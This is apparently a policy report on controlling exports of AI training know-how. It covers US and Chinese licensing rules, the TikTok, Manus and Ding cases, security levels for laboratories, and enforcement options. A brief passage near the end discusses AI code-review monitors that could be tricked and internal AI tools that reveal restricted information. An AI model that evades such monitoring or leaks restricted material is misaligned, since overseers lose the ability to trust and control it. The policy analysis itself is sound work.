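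### Which transfers count as exports

In ECRA's statement of policy, Congress called for controls on the release of critical technologies "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction". The outcome depends on whether a foreign person receives the technology, and where, rather than on the kind of contract. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation not incorporated in the United States.

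Suppose BIS has listed a secret training technique and requires a licence to send it to China. Without such a listing, or a letter from BIS imposing a similar requirement, most of the transfers below would need no licence unless the recipient was on a blacklist or intended a prohibited use.

| Transfer by a US developer | Export, deemed export or neither | What the licence would have to cover |
|---|---|---|
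| Outright sale to a Chinese company | Export | Sending or explaining the technique |
| Patent licence | Neither | Nothing, unless unpublished help comes with it |
| Trade-secret licence | Export | Disclosing the secret to the licensee |
| Joint venture | Export abroad, deemed export in the US | Each disclosure to the partner or its staff |
| Consulting | Either, if the advice reveals the technique | The advice itself |
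| Sale of the developer to a foreign buyer | Neither at first | Later disclosures to the new owner |
| Transfer to a subsidiary abroad | Export | Sending the technique to the subsidiary |
| Hiring a foreign national in the US | Deemed export | Showing the technique to the new employee |

A patent licence falls outside the rules because it gives permission to use an invention that the patent has already made public. Buyers often also want help making the invention work, and that help may include settings and code that the patent leaves out. A company that supplies this unpublished material has exported it, even if it calls the whole package a patent licence. Patents are probably the less important part of the trade, since a developer that wants to keep an efficiency technique secret will not patent it.

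In a joint venture the disclosures go on for years, and the partner may have owners of its own. If a licence application concerns an emerging technology controlled under section 4817, the Commerce Department may require the names of any foreign owners with a significant stake in a foreign partner. The department could then learn that a partner in Singapore is partly Chinese-owned before deciding on the application.

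Consulting is harder to police because the consultant may not send the client anything. A consultant who looks at a client's training logs and suggests a different learning rate may be drawing on a former employer's secret experiments, on published papers or on instinct. Only advice drawn from the secret experiments would be controlled, and the consultant may not be able to tell which source it came from. The power over US persons does not depend on the source of the advice, which is why the ENFORCE Act would have mattered so much, but that power currently applies to few civilian clients.

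A foreign company that buys an American developer owns its secrets but does not necessarily see them. Export law becomes relevant when the new parent company's engineers start reading the code. By then, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency group that can review such deals for national security risks, may have intervened. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) explains that Congress wrote section 4817 as part of a larger reform of the committee's powers. An emerging technology controlled under the section also counts as a critical technology in the committee's reviews, so listing a training method would draw more scrutiny to investments in any company that had it.

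Corporate groups get no general exemption for moving know-how between their own offices. Sending the technique to a London subsidiary would be an export to Britain. If the control applied only to China, that export would need no licence, but showing the technique to a Chinese national in the London office could count as a deemed reexport to China.

The deemed-export rule would probably affect more people than all the other rules combined. It assigns foreign employees to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in Shanghai who has become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading laboratories as high as 70 percent and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals would exclude most engineers. That is an overstatement,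 because many foreign-born engineers are US citizens or permanent residents, who are exempt from the rule. If half of that 70 percent are exempt, the rule would cover 35 percent of technical staff, which is still enough to disrupt almost every research team.

A company could reduce the damage by controlling what foreign employees see. Inside the United States, the rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the compiled form a computer runs. A Chinese national in San Francisco could therefore start a training run with a compiled program containing the secret optimiser, as long as nobody showed them the source code or explained how it worked. This might suit an operations team, but it would not work for someone whose job is to improve the optimiser.

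Hiring in the other direction is harder to control. When a Beijing laboratory recruits an American engineer from a US developer, the job offer and the flight are not exports, but the engineer needs a licence before disclosing the controlled technique to the new employer, even in conversation. If the laboratory incorporates a company in California and hires the engineer there, that company is not a foreign person, so the engineer can discuss the technique with American colleagues without exporting it. They need a licence before passing it to the Chinese parent. The law would not stop the engineer from using general skill in either case, but nobody has drawn a clear line between general skill and a secret the engineer has used every day for years.

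Under Section 4817, the Commerce Department need not require a licence when a US company sells or licenses a finished product with its associated technology, if the company generally offers both to its customers. The department can also exempt technology given to a foreign supplier that may use it only to fill the US company's order. If the department wrote that exception into the rule, a developer could share a filtering recipe without a licence with a contractor in India that cleans its data. A one-off sale of the recipe to a rival would fit neither exception.

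### The trade in training data and environments

American companies already sell Chinese developers something close to know-how. Firms such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor build specialised training data for AI laboratories, including "environments", which are simulated workplaces where a model practises a job. Each environment needs software for the model to use, a set of tasks, and checks on whether the model has succeeded. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites an estimate that a convincing copy of a workplace chat program costs about $300,000. Mercor assembled 256 professionals, averaging nearly 13 years' experience, to build one set of tests.

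Dagher cites reporting that the six leading Chinese laboratories spend over $500 million a year with American data companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis has reported that environments from Surge played a large part in improving models from two of those laboratories, Moonshot and Z.ai. Virtually no US law restricts these sales.

The closest existing law is the Justice Department's Data Security Program. President Biden ordered it in February 2024 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions, and the department had the regulation in place by April 2025. It restricts transactions that would give China and certain other countries Americans' personal data in bulk, and bans some outright, such as the sale of genomic data. But it excludes data, including trade secrets, that does not relate to an individual, so it does not cover a simulated accounting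 office.

In September 2026 Dagher proposed extending the programme. A new executive order would declare the supply of AI development services to countries of concern a national emergency, and the Justice Department would then list the kinds of data and the Chinese developers covered. Sales to the listed developers would be illegal. Sellers would have to establish who owned any other buyer and what it planned to train. Data that anyone can download would stay exempt. Dagher expects the rule to be enforceable because there are few sellers and they have only a handful of well-known customers.

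The proposal uses sanctions law, which has an advantage over ECRA because it covers transactions, so the government would not have to show that a controlled technology had reached a foreign person. US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But sanctions law has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, and the original data programme took more than a year to go from order to regulation. To avoid the protection for informational materials, Dagher aims the rule at data made to a customer's specification and treats the sale as a service.

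Training data is still different from efficiency know-how. The buyer of an environment gets something to train on, but does not learn how an American laboratory chooses among thousands of environments, how long it trains on each or how it stops the model from cheating. Those methods are know-how, and Dagher's rule would not cover a laboratory that sold only the methods.

Selling training exercises can also spread know-how, though. Laboratories test a model, find what it still cannot do and order more exercises, so a supplier gradually learns what its customers are working on and which kinds of exercise they keep buying. If it serves both American and Chinese laboratories, its staff could pass on some of that knowledge without selling any secrets, just by advising a Chinese customer on what to order next. A ban on the sales would end that contact along with the trade. An export control limited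 to training techniques would let the trade continue, but someone would have to decide whether advice to buy more spreadsheet tasks, for example, counts as customer service or controlled technology.

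## China's licensing of algorithm exports

Since August 2020, Chinese companies have needed a government licence to export the technology behind personalised recommendations, such as the program that picks the next video in an app. This technology does not make frontier training cheaper, but the rule is an example of an export control on algorithms that a government has adopted, and it has affected one very large deal. A draft from October 2026 would extend the licensing requirement to methods for training large models.

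### The catalogue and its AI entries

The rule is part of the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology issue jointly. They first published it in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and July 2025, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The version in force, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), has 23 prohibited entries and 109 restricted ones, covering technologies as different as jet engine cores and the making of Xuan paper, which calligraphers use.

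Most of the AI techniques are in restricted entry 086501X, "information processing technology", which has 18 parts. One part covers AI interfaces designed for Chinese and ethnic minority languages. The last covers "personalized information push service technology". It lists methods for learning users' preferences, detecting them in real time, modelling the features of content and matching content to users' preferences, along with the large computing systems that support recommendations.

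This wording describes what the technology does without revealing how it works, so the public list doesn't give away a secret. But the wording is also broad. *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规* (2025), a Chinese-language legal briefing on technology exports from Mondaq, notes that the text alone could cover recommendation algorithms used by a great many internet companies. The wording has no numerical threshold, whereas the part on translation software applies only to programs that score above 4.5 out of 5 on a Chinese assessment scale.

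Some of the catalogue's entries are also outdated. After four revisions, entry 086501X still covers videotex, a forerunner of the web from around 1980. Two other entries restrict parallel-processing technology and software for supercomputers that perform at least 97 trillion operations per second. A single Nvidia H100 performs about ten times that many in the low-precision arithmetic used for AI training, although supercomputer ratings usually count more precise operations. Read literally, these two entries might already cover some methods for splitting a training run across many chips. The ministries probably don't rely on that reading, since their 2026 draft has separate entries for AI clusters.

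### How a company gets a licence

An exporter of restricted technology needs approval twice. Before signing a contract, it applies to the provincial commerce department, which reviews the technology together with the science authorities and can issue a letter of intent. The exporter then signs the contract and applies for the export licence. An exporter of technology that the catalogue does not list only has to register the contract.

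Chinese regulations define a technology export as a transfer from inside China to outside it through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. This includes trade-secret transfers, technical services and, unlike under the US rules, patent licences. Transfers within a corporate group are not exempt. But the technology must leave the country, so the definition does not obviously cover an engineer in Beijing who explains a method to a foreign colleague there. The separate law on dual-use items is wider. Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* (2026) explains that it also applies when Chinese citizens or organisations supply controlled items to foreigners. The briefing also describes a faster route under the Foreign Trade Law, which lets the Commerce Ministry temporarily restrict an unlisted technology with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet.

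The licensing system's effect in ordinary cases is hard to judge. The 2025 briefing reports that few companies apply under the recommendation entry and that there is no public record of the decisions. Provincial officials disagree about whether a foreigner who buys shares in a Chinese company has imported its technology. Some treat a change of shareholders as a transfer by investment, while others think a transfer occurs only if the company contributes the technology itself as capital. This disagreement matters because the two best-known cases both began with the sale of a business.

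### TikTok and the 2020 revision

In 2020, the Trump administration told TikTok to sell its American business to a US company or face a ban, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). On August 28 of that year, China's Commerce Ministry published a revised catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. The lawyers Jing, Li and colleagues count 53 affected items, including 23 new restrictions. The revision didn't name TikTok or its Chinese parent, ByteDance, but the state news agency Xinhua linked two of the additions to TikTok, according to CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog of Prohibited or Restricted Technology*.

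Cui Fan, a Chinese expert on trade law, told Xinhua that ByteDance should go through the licensing procedure if it planned to export related technologies. Preliminary approval could take up to 30 days, according to Gulf News' *China late on Friday revised a list of technologies*. ByteDance could still sell the American business, but a buyer could no longer count on getting the software that made people want the app. The revision gave Chinese officials a say in a sale that the US government was trying to force.

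ByteDance still had not sold in September 2025, when the outline of another deal emerged. Marketplace's *Export controls on TikTok's algorithm are unique but not unprecedented* described a group of American investors, including Oracle and the private equity firm Silver Lake, that would take over TikTok's US operations. Their joint venture would reportedly run a licensed copy of the algorithm. Because the article covers only a possible deal, it does not establish what the parties finally agreed about the algorithm, or whether Chinese officials licensed its export.

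How much know-how a licensed copy transfers depends on what comes with it. If the joint venture gets only a compiled program, it can recommend videos without learning much about how ByteDance built the system. To retrain the algorithm on American users' data, the venture's engineers would also need training code and settings, or ByteDance's help, and would learn more of the method in the process. Chinese law would treat either arrangement as an export, even if ByteDance kept ownership, because it would give someone abroad the right to use the technology.

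The long delay in the sale is weak evidence that licensing can stop a company from exporting an algorithm. A company under pressure to sell has little reason to evade a rule that makes the sale harder. The case would be stronger evidence of compliance if ByteDance had wanted to export the algorithm and Chinese officials had stopped it.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

The Manus case comes closer to that, because the owners wanted to sell. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step work with little supervision. The company had moved to Singapore but kept strong links to China. Meta bought it in late December 2025 for about $2 billion, according to Caixin Global's *China orders reversal of Meta's $2 billion Manus deal* (2026). Meta said no Chinese ownership would remain and Manus would end its services and operations in China.

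On January 8, 2026, the Commerce Ministry announced that it would check whether Meta's acquisition of Manus complied with the rules on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* cites a *Financial Times* report that the ministry was considering whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore and then sell to Meta. Quartz's *China blocks Meta Manus acquisition* (2026) cites people who told Reuters that in March officials called the two founders to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving China.

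China blocked the deal on April 27, but on a different legal ground. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase through the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, and ordered the parties to undo it. BNN Bloomberg's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the commission gave no reasons. Officials therefore never publicly decided whether the move to Singapore had required an export licence, the most important question for a control on know-how.

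Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* doubted that the order would be easy to enforce, since neither company was in China. The founders were in China, however, which presumably gave officials some leverage. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) later described the deal as reversed. But Meta had owned Manus for about four months by the time of the order, and Quartz reported that work at its Singapore site was continuing. Returning the shares and money would not remove any know-how that Meta's engineers had gained from their new colleagues.

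### How far the cases apply to training methods

Both transfers were easy for officials to notice, because the US government publicly demanded one sale and Meta announced the other. Each deal required contracts and a change of ownership, and involved people or a business that China could reach. A similar control would probably work against an American developer that openly sold its training recipe to a foreign company, because the seller would not want to lose its other business over one contract.

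A training method can also move without a deal. An engineer who changes jobs may remember it, and a researcher may work it out from papers. Neither case discussed above tested whether the catalogue applies to such transfers. Reviewers in the Manus case apparently considered staff relocation, but the final decision was about the purchase.

Recommendation algorithms also differ from AI training methods in what a buyer needs to use them. A recommendation algorithm is most valuable inside a running app that constantly supplies data on what users watch. A buyer that wants TikTok's results needs a large working system and usually the seller's continuing help, which gives officials time to step in. A laboratory that already has chips and data might need only a few pages to use a better method of filtering training data. ByteDance could also do business abroad while keeping its algorithm in China,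 because users can get TikTok's recommendations without anyone receiving the algorithm.

### The October 2026 draft

On October 16, 2026, the two ministries proposed 40 additions to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, and this time they included efficiency know-how. The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of certain large models. ChinaTalk lists this technology as weights, key checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code, architecture, and technology for "training optimization and inference acceleration". Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a briefing by a Beijing law firm, warns companies to check whether they are sending any of these abroad, even without a complete model.

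A model qualifies if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if it has at least 2 trillion weights, or if it ranks in the world's top ten on one of several measures. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the operations threshold by October 20, and the largest training run had used about 2 × 10²⁵. Four released Chinese models had passed the weights threshold. A developer could avoid the weights threshold by building a slightly smaller model, and better training methods would help it stay below the operations threshold.

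The ranking test could close part of that gap, because its measures include training efficiency, according to ChinaTalk. A developer's methods could therefore come under control just because its small model is unusually efficient to train. But the draft names no organisation to do the ranking, and existing rankings often disagree. It is also unclear how a company should classify an optimiser that it uses for both a covered model and an uncovered one. China's draft does not call for proof that a method is "required" for a controlled model, as the Wassenaar standards would, but it still depends on a link between the method and a model.

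Other entries cover methods for connecting and scheduling clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips and for keeping them running when parts fail. A test based on operations would miss this know-how.

The ministries would exempt anything already in the public domain, such as technology published in an academic paper or an open-source release. The Commerce Ministry's answers to questions about the draft, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), also promise automatic licences for some other exports. Under the proposal, a Chinese developer with a covered model would be treated roughly as follows.

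| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreign customers use the model through an app or programming interface | Outside the control |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer | Export that needs a licence |
| Licenses an unpublished training method to a foreign laboratory | Export that needs a licence |
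| Releases the technology as open source | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Shares a method that is already in a published paper | Outside the control |

The licence requirements were not yet law in early December. The comment period closed on November 15, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the changes a proposal on December 3. The previous revision took about six months from consultation to publication.

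Since October 16, however, exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let a foreign entity take ownership or control of it. Exports already under way on that date also count, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). According to ChinaTalk, the trigger for a change of control "effectively codifies the Manus case", and moving a company's registered home abroad would no longer help. That seems right for technology still in China at the time of the sale. If a start-up has already moved its code to Singapore, officials would need to catch that earlier export instead.

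Hiring is not one of the three triggers, though the Commerce Ministry can add others. A researcher who knows the details of an unpublished optimiser and moves from a Beijing laboratory to one in Singapore does not sign a licence or transfer a company. However, the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which, according to ChinaTalk, may refer to open-source releases and code shared within a corporate group.

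The first reported registrations went quickly. By October 22, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). State media had an interest in reassuring companies, and the report does not mention any transfer of unpublished training methods. Alibaba has released its latest flagship model without the weights, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. They connect the draft mainly with developers' efforts to make their models less useful for hacking, and Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons to withhold the weights.

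## Detecting and punishing unlicensed transfers

Every export control relies first on the exporter to notice that a transfer needs a licence. Officials have further chances to catch a mistake with chips, because a shipment has an invoice and serial numbers and passes through customs. An unpublished training method can leave the country without any of these. SIPRI notes that authorities see far less of such intangible transfers and need special procedures to prove a violation, such as audits that use digital forensics. Forensics can recover traces of a copied file but not of a method passed on in conversation.

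### From the company's files to a BIS investigation

Suppose BIS has listed one developer's recipe for filtering web pages and requires a licence to send it to China. The company first has to find the recipe, which is spread across a code repository, a slide deck, several months of chat messages and the memories of perhaps 40 people. Lawyers can label the files, but only the researchers know which details make up the controlled technique, and those details change as the team improves them.

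The company then restricts the files to staff who need them and checks whether any of those people are foreign nationals whose access would count as a deemed export. Before it shares the recipe with an outsider, it checks whether the recipient is on the government's blacklists, finds out who owns the recipient and asks how the recipe will be used. If the transfer needs a licence, the company describes the technique, the recipient and the purpose to BIS and waits for an answer. It must keep records of the transfer for five years.

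These measures can work for a planned sale, but a casual conversation can bypass them. Suppose one of the researchers has dinner at a conference with a former colleague who now works in Beijing, and mentions that the filter works best if it lets through a tenth of the badly graded pages. That brief remark may be the most valuable part of the recipe, yet nobody screens the colleague, applies for a licence or makes a record. SIPRI warns that some researchers may not realise they are exporters, and this one may think of the remark as ordinary conversation about work.

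BIS would have little chance of detecting an unlicensed transfer of know-how. An officer can visit a foreign data centre and check the number of servers against the licence, but a leak of know-how leaves nothing to count. The company that developed the know-how still has it, and the recipient's next model looks like any other good model. If officials become suspicious, they can demand records and question staff, but the recipient can say it found the same technique in its own experiments, and that may be true. Evidence will therefore usually come from inside the company, either from someone who reports the transfer or from a log of copied files.

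### RAND's five levels of security

Since BIS can see so little, a control would depend heavily on how well developers guard their know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts, half at the May 2025 workshop and half in writing, how know-how leaks and what would prevent it. The study lists 44 routes of loss, including software intrusions, bribery and compromised suppliers, 38 of which come from an earlier RAND study of model weights. The other six matter more for know-how than for weights, mostly because people can see know-how, overhear it, remember it or accidentally reveal it in conversation.

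For each route, the experts judged whether attackers of five strengths could use it and whether defences would work. The researchers turned the yes-or-no answers into scores and used the gaps between attack and defence to set five levels of security. The experts worried most about people, including staff who talk too freely and employees who leave. Even the weakest attackers could use several routes, because these depend more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

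| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | How the company divides its know-how | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | No formal division | Very little |
| 2 | A skilled individual with several weeks and $10,000 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Small |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Named compartments, each with a list of authorised staff | Noticeable: no personal devices for research, and software that watches for unusual behaviour |
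| 4 | A state operation with 100 people, a year and $10 million | Encryption and operating systems keep compartments apart | Severe: limits on travel, remote work and publication |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | Extreme: no remote work, and possibly living quarters on site |

RAND treats compartmentalisation, giving each person only part of the know-how, as the central principle of the scheme. Model weights are an enormous file, so a company can protect them by keeping them on a few servers and limiting how much data leaves. A sentence about an optimiser is small enough to get past any such limit, so the company has to reduce how many people know it. At level 4, even a foreign government's spy on the staff should be able to learn about only one area of the work.

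Compartments also hinder research. Because training techniques interact, a team that cannot see the new optimiser will struggle to find out why its data filter has stopped helping. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which makes the level 5 ban on working in two top compartments particularly hard to comply with.

A researcher at a level 4 laboratory would leave personal devices outside the secure area and be checked on the way out. They could work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and AI coding assistants would have to run locally. They would also have to report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and submit publications for review. Some holidays would be compulsory, because irregularities can surface while the usual person is away. At level 5, the most sensitive work would move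 to buildings with no outside network connection, where staff would need government-style clearances.

The study is more reliable on how know-how leaks than on how these restrictions would affect a laboratory's output. It relies on expert judgement rather than a count of actual losses, and only one of the 20 participants listed AI research as an area of expertise. Most participants agreed that the strong measures at the upper levels had significant drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justified them.

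### If a level became a licence condition

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote the RAND levels as voluntary benchmarks for companies that choose their own security, and they say the benchmarks are not a compliance regime. BIS could still use them, for example by licensing a joint venture in Singapore on condition that both partners meet level 3.

BIS could then penalise a company for breaking the condition without proving that any know-how had leaked. Breaches would also be much easier to observe than a leak in casual conversation. An inspector could check whether researchers used personal laptops, whether each compartment had a list of authorised staff, and whether the company closed the accounts of people who left.

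BIS would first have to rewrite RAND's levels, because RAND defines each one by the attacker it should defeat and accepts that a company may get the same protection by other means. A company facing a fine needs to know exactly which measures it must have, and an inspector needs a test for each. The condition would also bind only companies that apply for licences. BIS could cover more companies by offering an exemption, such as letting a level 3 company share listed know-how with its foreign staff without individual licences.

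Level 3 is probably the most that BIS could demand soon. RAND compares it to what security-conscious defence contractors already do, whereas levels 4 and 5 need special buildings, long preparation and possibly the government's help with vetting. But level 3 is meant to stop criminals and insiders, while supporters of a control worry most about foreign intelligence services, which levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop.

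### What prosecutors have to prove

The United States already prosecutes people who take know-how without permission, under laws that apply whether or not it is on a control list. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences, trade-secret theft and economic espionage. Federal wiretap law covers secret recordings. An export offence under ECRA has different elements from these offences.

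| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term per count |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret theft | The defendant knowingly took a trade secret, intending to benefit someone other than the owner and intending or knowing that this would harm the owner | 10 years |
| Economic espionage | The defendant knowingly took a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government or a body or agent working for it | 15 years |
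| Interception of oral communications | The defendant intentionally recorded a private conversation without consent, or tried to | 5 years |
| Criminal export violation | The technology needed a licence, and the defendant wilfully exported it without one, or tried to | 20 years |

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A company with careless security may therefore lose the protection of trade-secret law. But the law does not require officials to identify a technique in advance, so it avoids most of the problems of defining which techniques are covered.

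The most important difference between trade secret law and export controls is whether the owner's consent makes a transfer legal. A company that sells its own training recipe to a Chinese laboratory has stolen nothing, so only an export rule could stop the sale. If an engineer takes the recipe to an American competitor in the same city, it may be theft, but it is not an export. A criminal export case also requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully, which in practice means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. An engineer could plausibly deny knowing this if the definition of controlled know-how were vague. BIS can generally impose an administrative fine without proving wilfulness.

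The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, failed in part because of the legal requirements for proving economic espionage. For about a year from May 2022, Ding copied confidential files to a personal cloud account. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the 2025 indictment put the number at more than 1,000. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together in training, which is close to efficiency know-how. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. A document for the second company contained the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform.

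In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. None of the 14 counts was an export offence. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that between May 2022 and April 2023 Ding knew or intended that the copying would benefit the Chinese government, according to the order quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only in late 2023, so the application was probably weak evidence of Ding's intent months earlier.

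The theft convictions stood; on September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for the seriousness of the theft. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network, using a penalty that can affect companies American courts cannot try. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, counts five Chinese entities in the network.

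With an export charge, prosecutors would not have had to show who in China was meant to benefit. But they would have had to prove that controlled technology left the country or reached a foreign person, whereas for theft it was enough to show that Ding took the files. Ding became a US permanent resident in 2021, so reading the files at work after that was not a deemed export, and copying them to a private account is not clearly an export either.

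On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). People often discussed unpublished research and technical progress in that room. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that the company then installed a camera, which the FBI says filmed an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, checking behind the television. OpenAI reported its findings to the FBI, and agents arrested Alfozan on October 9. The company has seen no sign that he improperly accessed or removed model weights or source code.

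The October 27 indictment charges Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, not with trade-secret theft or economic espionage, as Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) notes. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. In mid-November, prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. But in a November 23 filing, described in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), they reported dozens of recordings made at OpenAI in September, many with discussions of possible trade secrets, and frequent contact between Alfozan and people affiliated with the Saudi government. Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia.

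The next day a judge ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. The trial is due to start on January 20, 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The interception charge does not require prosecutors to show what the recordings were worth or who would have received them. An export charge would require proof that the recordings contained controlled technology and that Alfozan had sent it abroad or disclosed it to a foreign person, or tried to. Because Alfozan is also a permanent resident, recording a meeting would not be enough.

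One case depends on copied files, and the other on a device and audio files. An employee who was allowed into the meeting and remembered what was said would leave no such evidence. The law can cover a remembered secret, but a prosecutor would need a witness or a message to prove that the employee had passed it on. If the employee had already moved to Beijing, a trial would be unlikely because the United States and China have no extradition treaty.

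### Borrowing from plans for a research ban

Scher catalogues 28 ways to check compliance with an international ban on frontier AI research. Eight deal with secret projects, twelve with declared organisations and five with the use of chips, and three would limit the spread of knowledge and capable models. An export rule could use only some of these, because it would restrict only the methods developers pass on and leave them free to discover new ones.

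Whistleblowers are the best fit for detecting unlicensed transfers, since colleagues may be the only people who know about them. Toner told the Senate that existing laws leave most AI whistleblowers unprotected because those laws cover only reports of illegal activity. This matters less here because an unlicensed transfer would be illegal. The Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes it as a programme at BIS to encourage reports of illegal exports. Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act* adds that it includes financial awards, confidentiality and protection against retaliation. Although the act is named for chips, the programme might also help detect transfers of know-how if BIS had a rule that covered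 them.

The awards might be too small, however, to justify risking a career at a leading AI company. Scher models them on those of the US securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. When a researcher gives a technique away for free, the maximum administrative fine is about $374,000, so the same percentages would give the whistleblower $37,000 to $112,000.

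Records and audits could also help detect unlicensed transfers. A company could keep logs of file access, meeting notes and code changes, and hand them over on request. Scher considers this easier to introduce than placing auditors inside companies, but weaker as evidence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission provides the precedent for permanent auditors, having kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. At an AI laboratory, an auditor could check whether people's behavior matches the official access lists. But an auditor who understood the techniques well enough to do the job would be one more person who could leak them.

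Code review would need more adaptation. Under a research ban, an AI system would read a developer's code and report any new training algorithm, without showing the code to human inspectors. Under an export rule, it would instead look for controlled techniques in material leaving the company. To do that, it would need information about those techniques, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools with broad access can reveal restricted information to unauthorised staff. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the review had run every time and that nobody had tricked the AI.

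Most of the other methods are for finding forbidden research. Watching chips for signs of banned experiments would be pointless when the experiments are legal. Testing models for unexplained improvements might show that a Chinese laboratory had better training techniques, but not whether it had invented them or obtained them from an American company. Reviewing the laboratory's training code would be more informative, but China would have to let foreign inspectors in, which it has no reason to do without a treaty. Stings and intelligence gathering could expose a buyer of secrets, but governments can use both against spies without any new export rule.

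Scher warns that governments could misuse these methods for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research, and that the monitoring itself could leak secrets. These risks are small for whistleblowing and much larger for software that records everything an employee does. Such software would still miss conversations outside work, such as at dinner, so an agency determined to catch those would have to watch researchers' private lives. Foreign researchers would probably get most of the attention, because the deemed-export rule depends on nationality.

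### BIS's staff and the bills in Congress

The maximum penalties for export violations are already severe, but it is less clear that BIS can find violations. The bureau has persistent trouble recruiting and keeping specialists, according to *Shreve Introduces Legislation To Protect Critical U.S. Technologies From China* (Office of Congressman Jefferson Shreve, 2026). In *Cramer, Kim Introduce Legislation to Ensure American Export Security* (Office of Senator Cramer), Senator Andy Kim also mentions reports that the bureau is underfunded. The shortage of specialists would be worse for know-how than for chips, because investigators would have to recognise a valuable training technique, and AI companies also want to hire people who can do that.

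In August 2026, Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced four bills, according to The Siasat Daily. One of them, the BIS STRENGTH Act, would let the bureau hire up to 25 specialists at a time from outside the civil service, for up to five years each. That might be enough people to draft a definition and investigate a few suspected leaks, but not to station auditors at every large developer.

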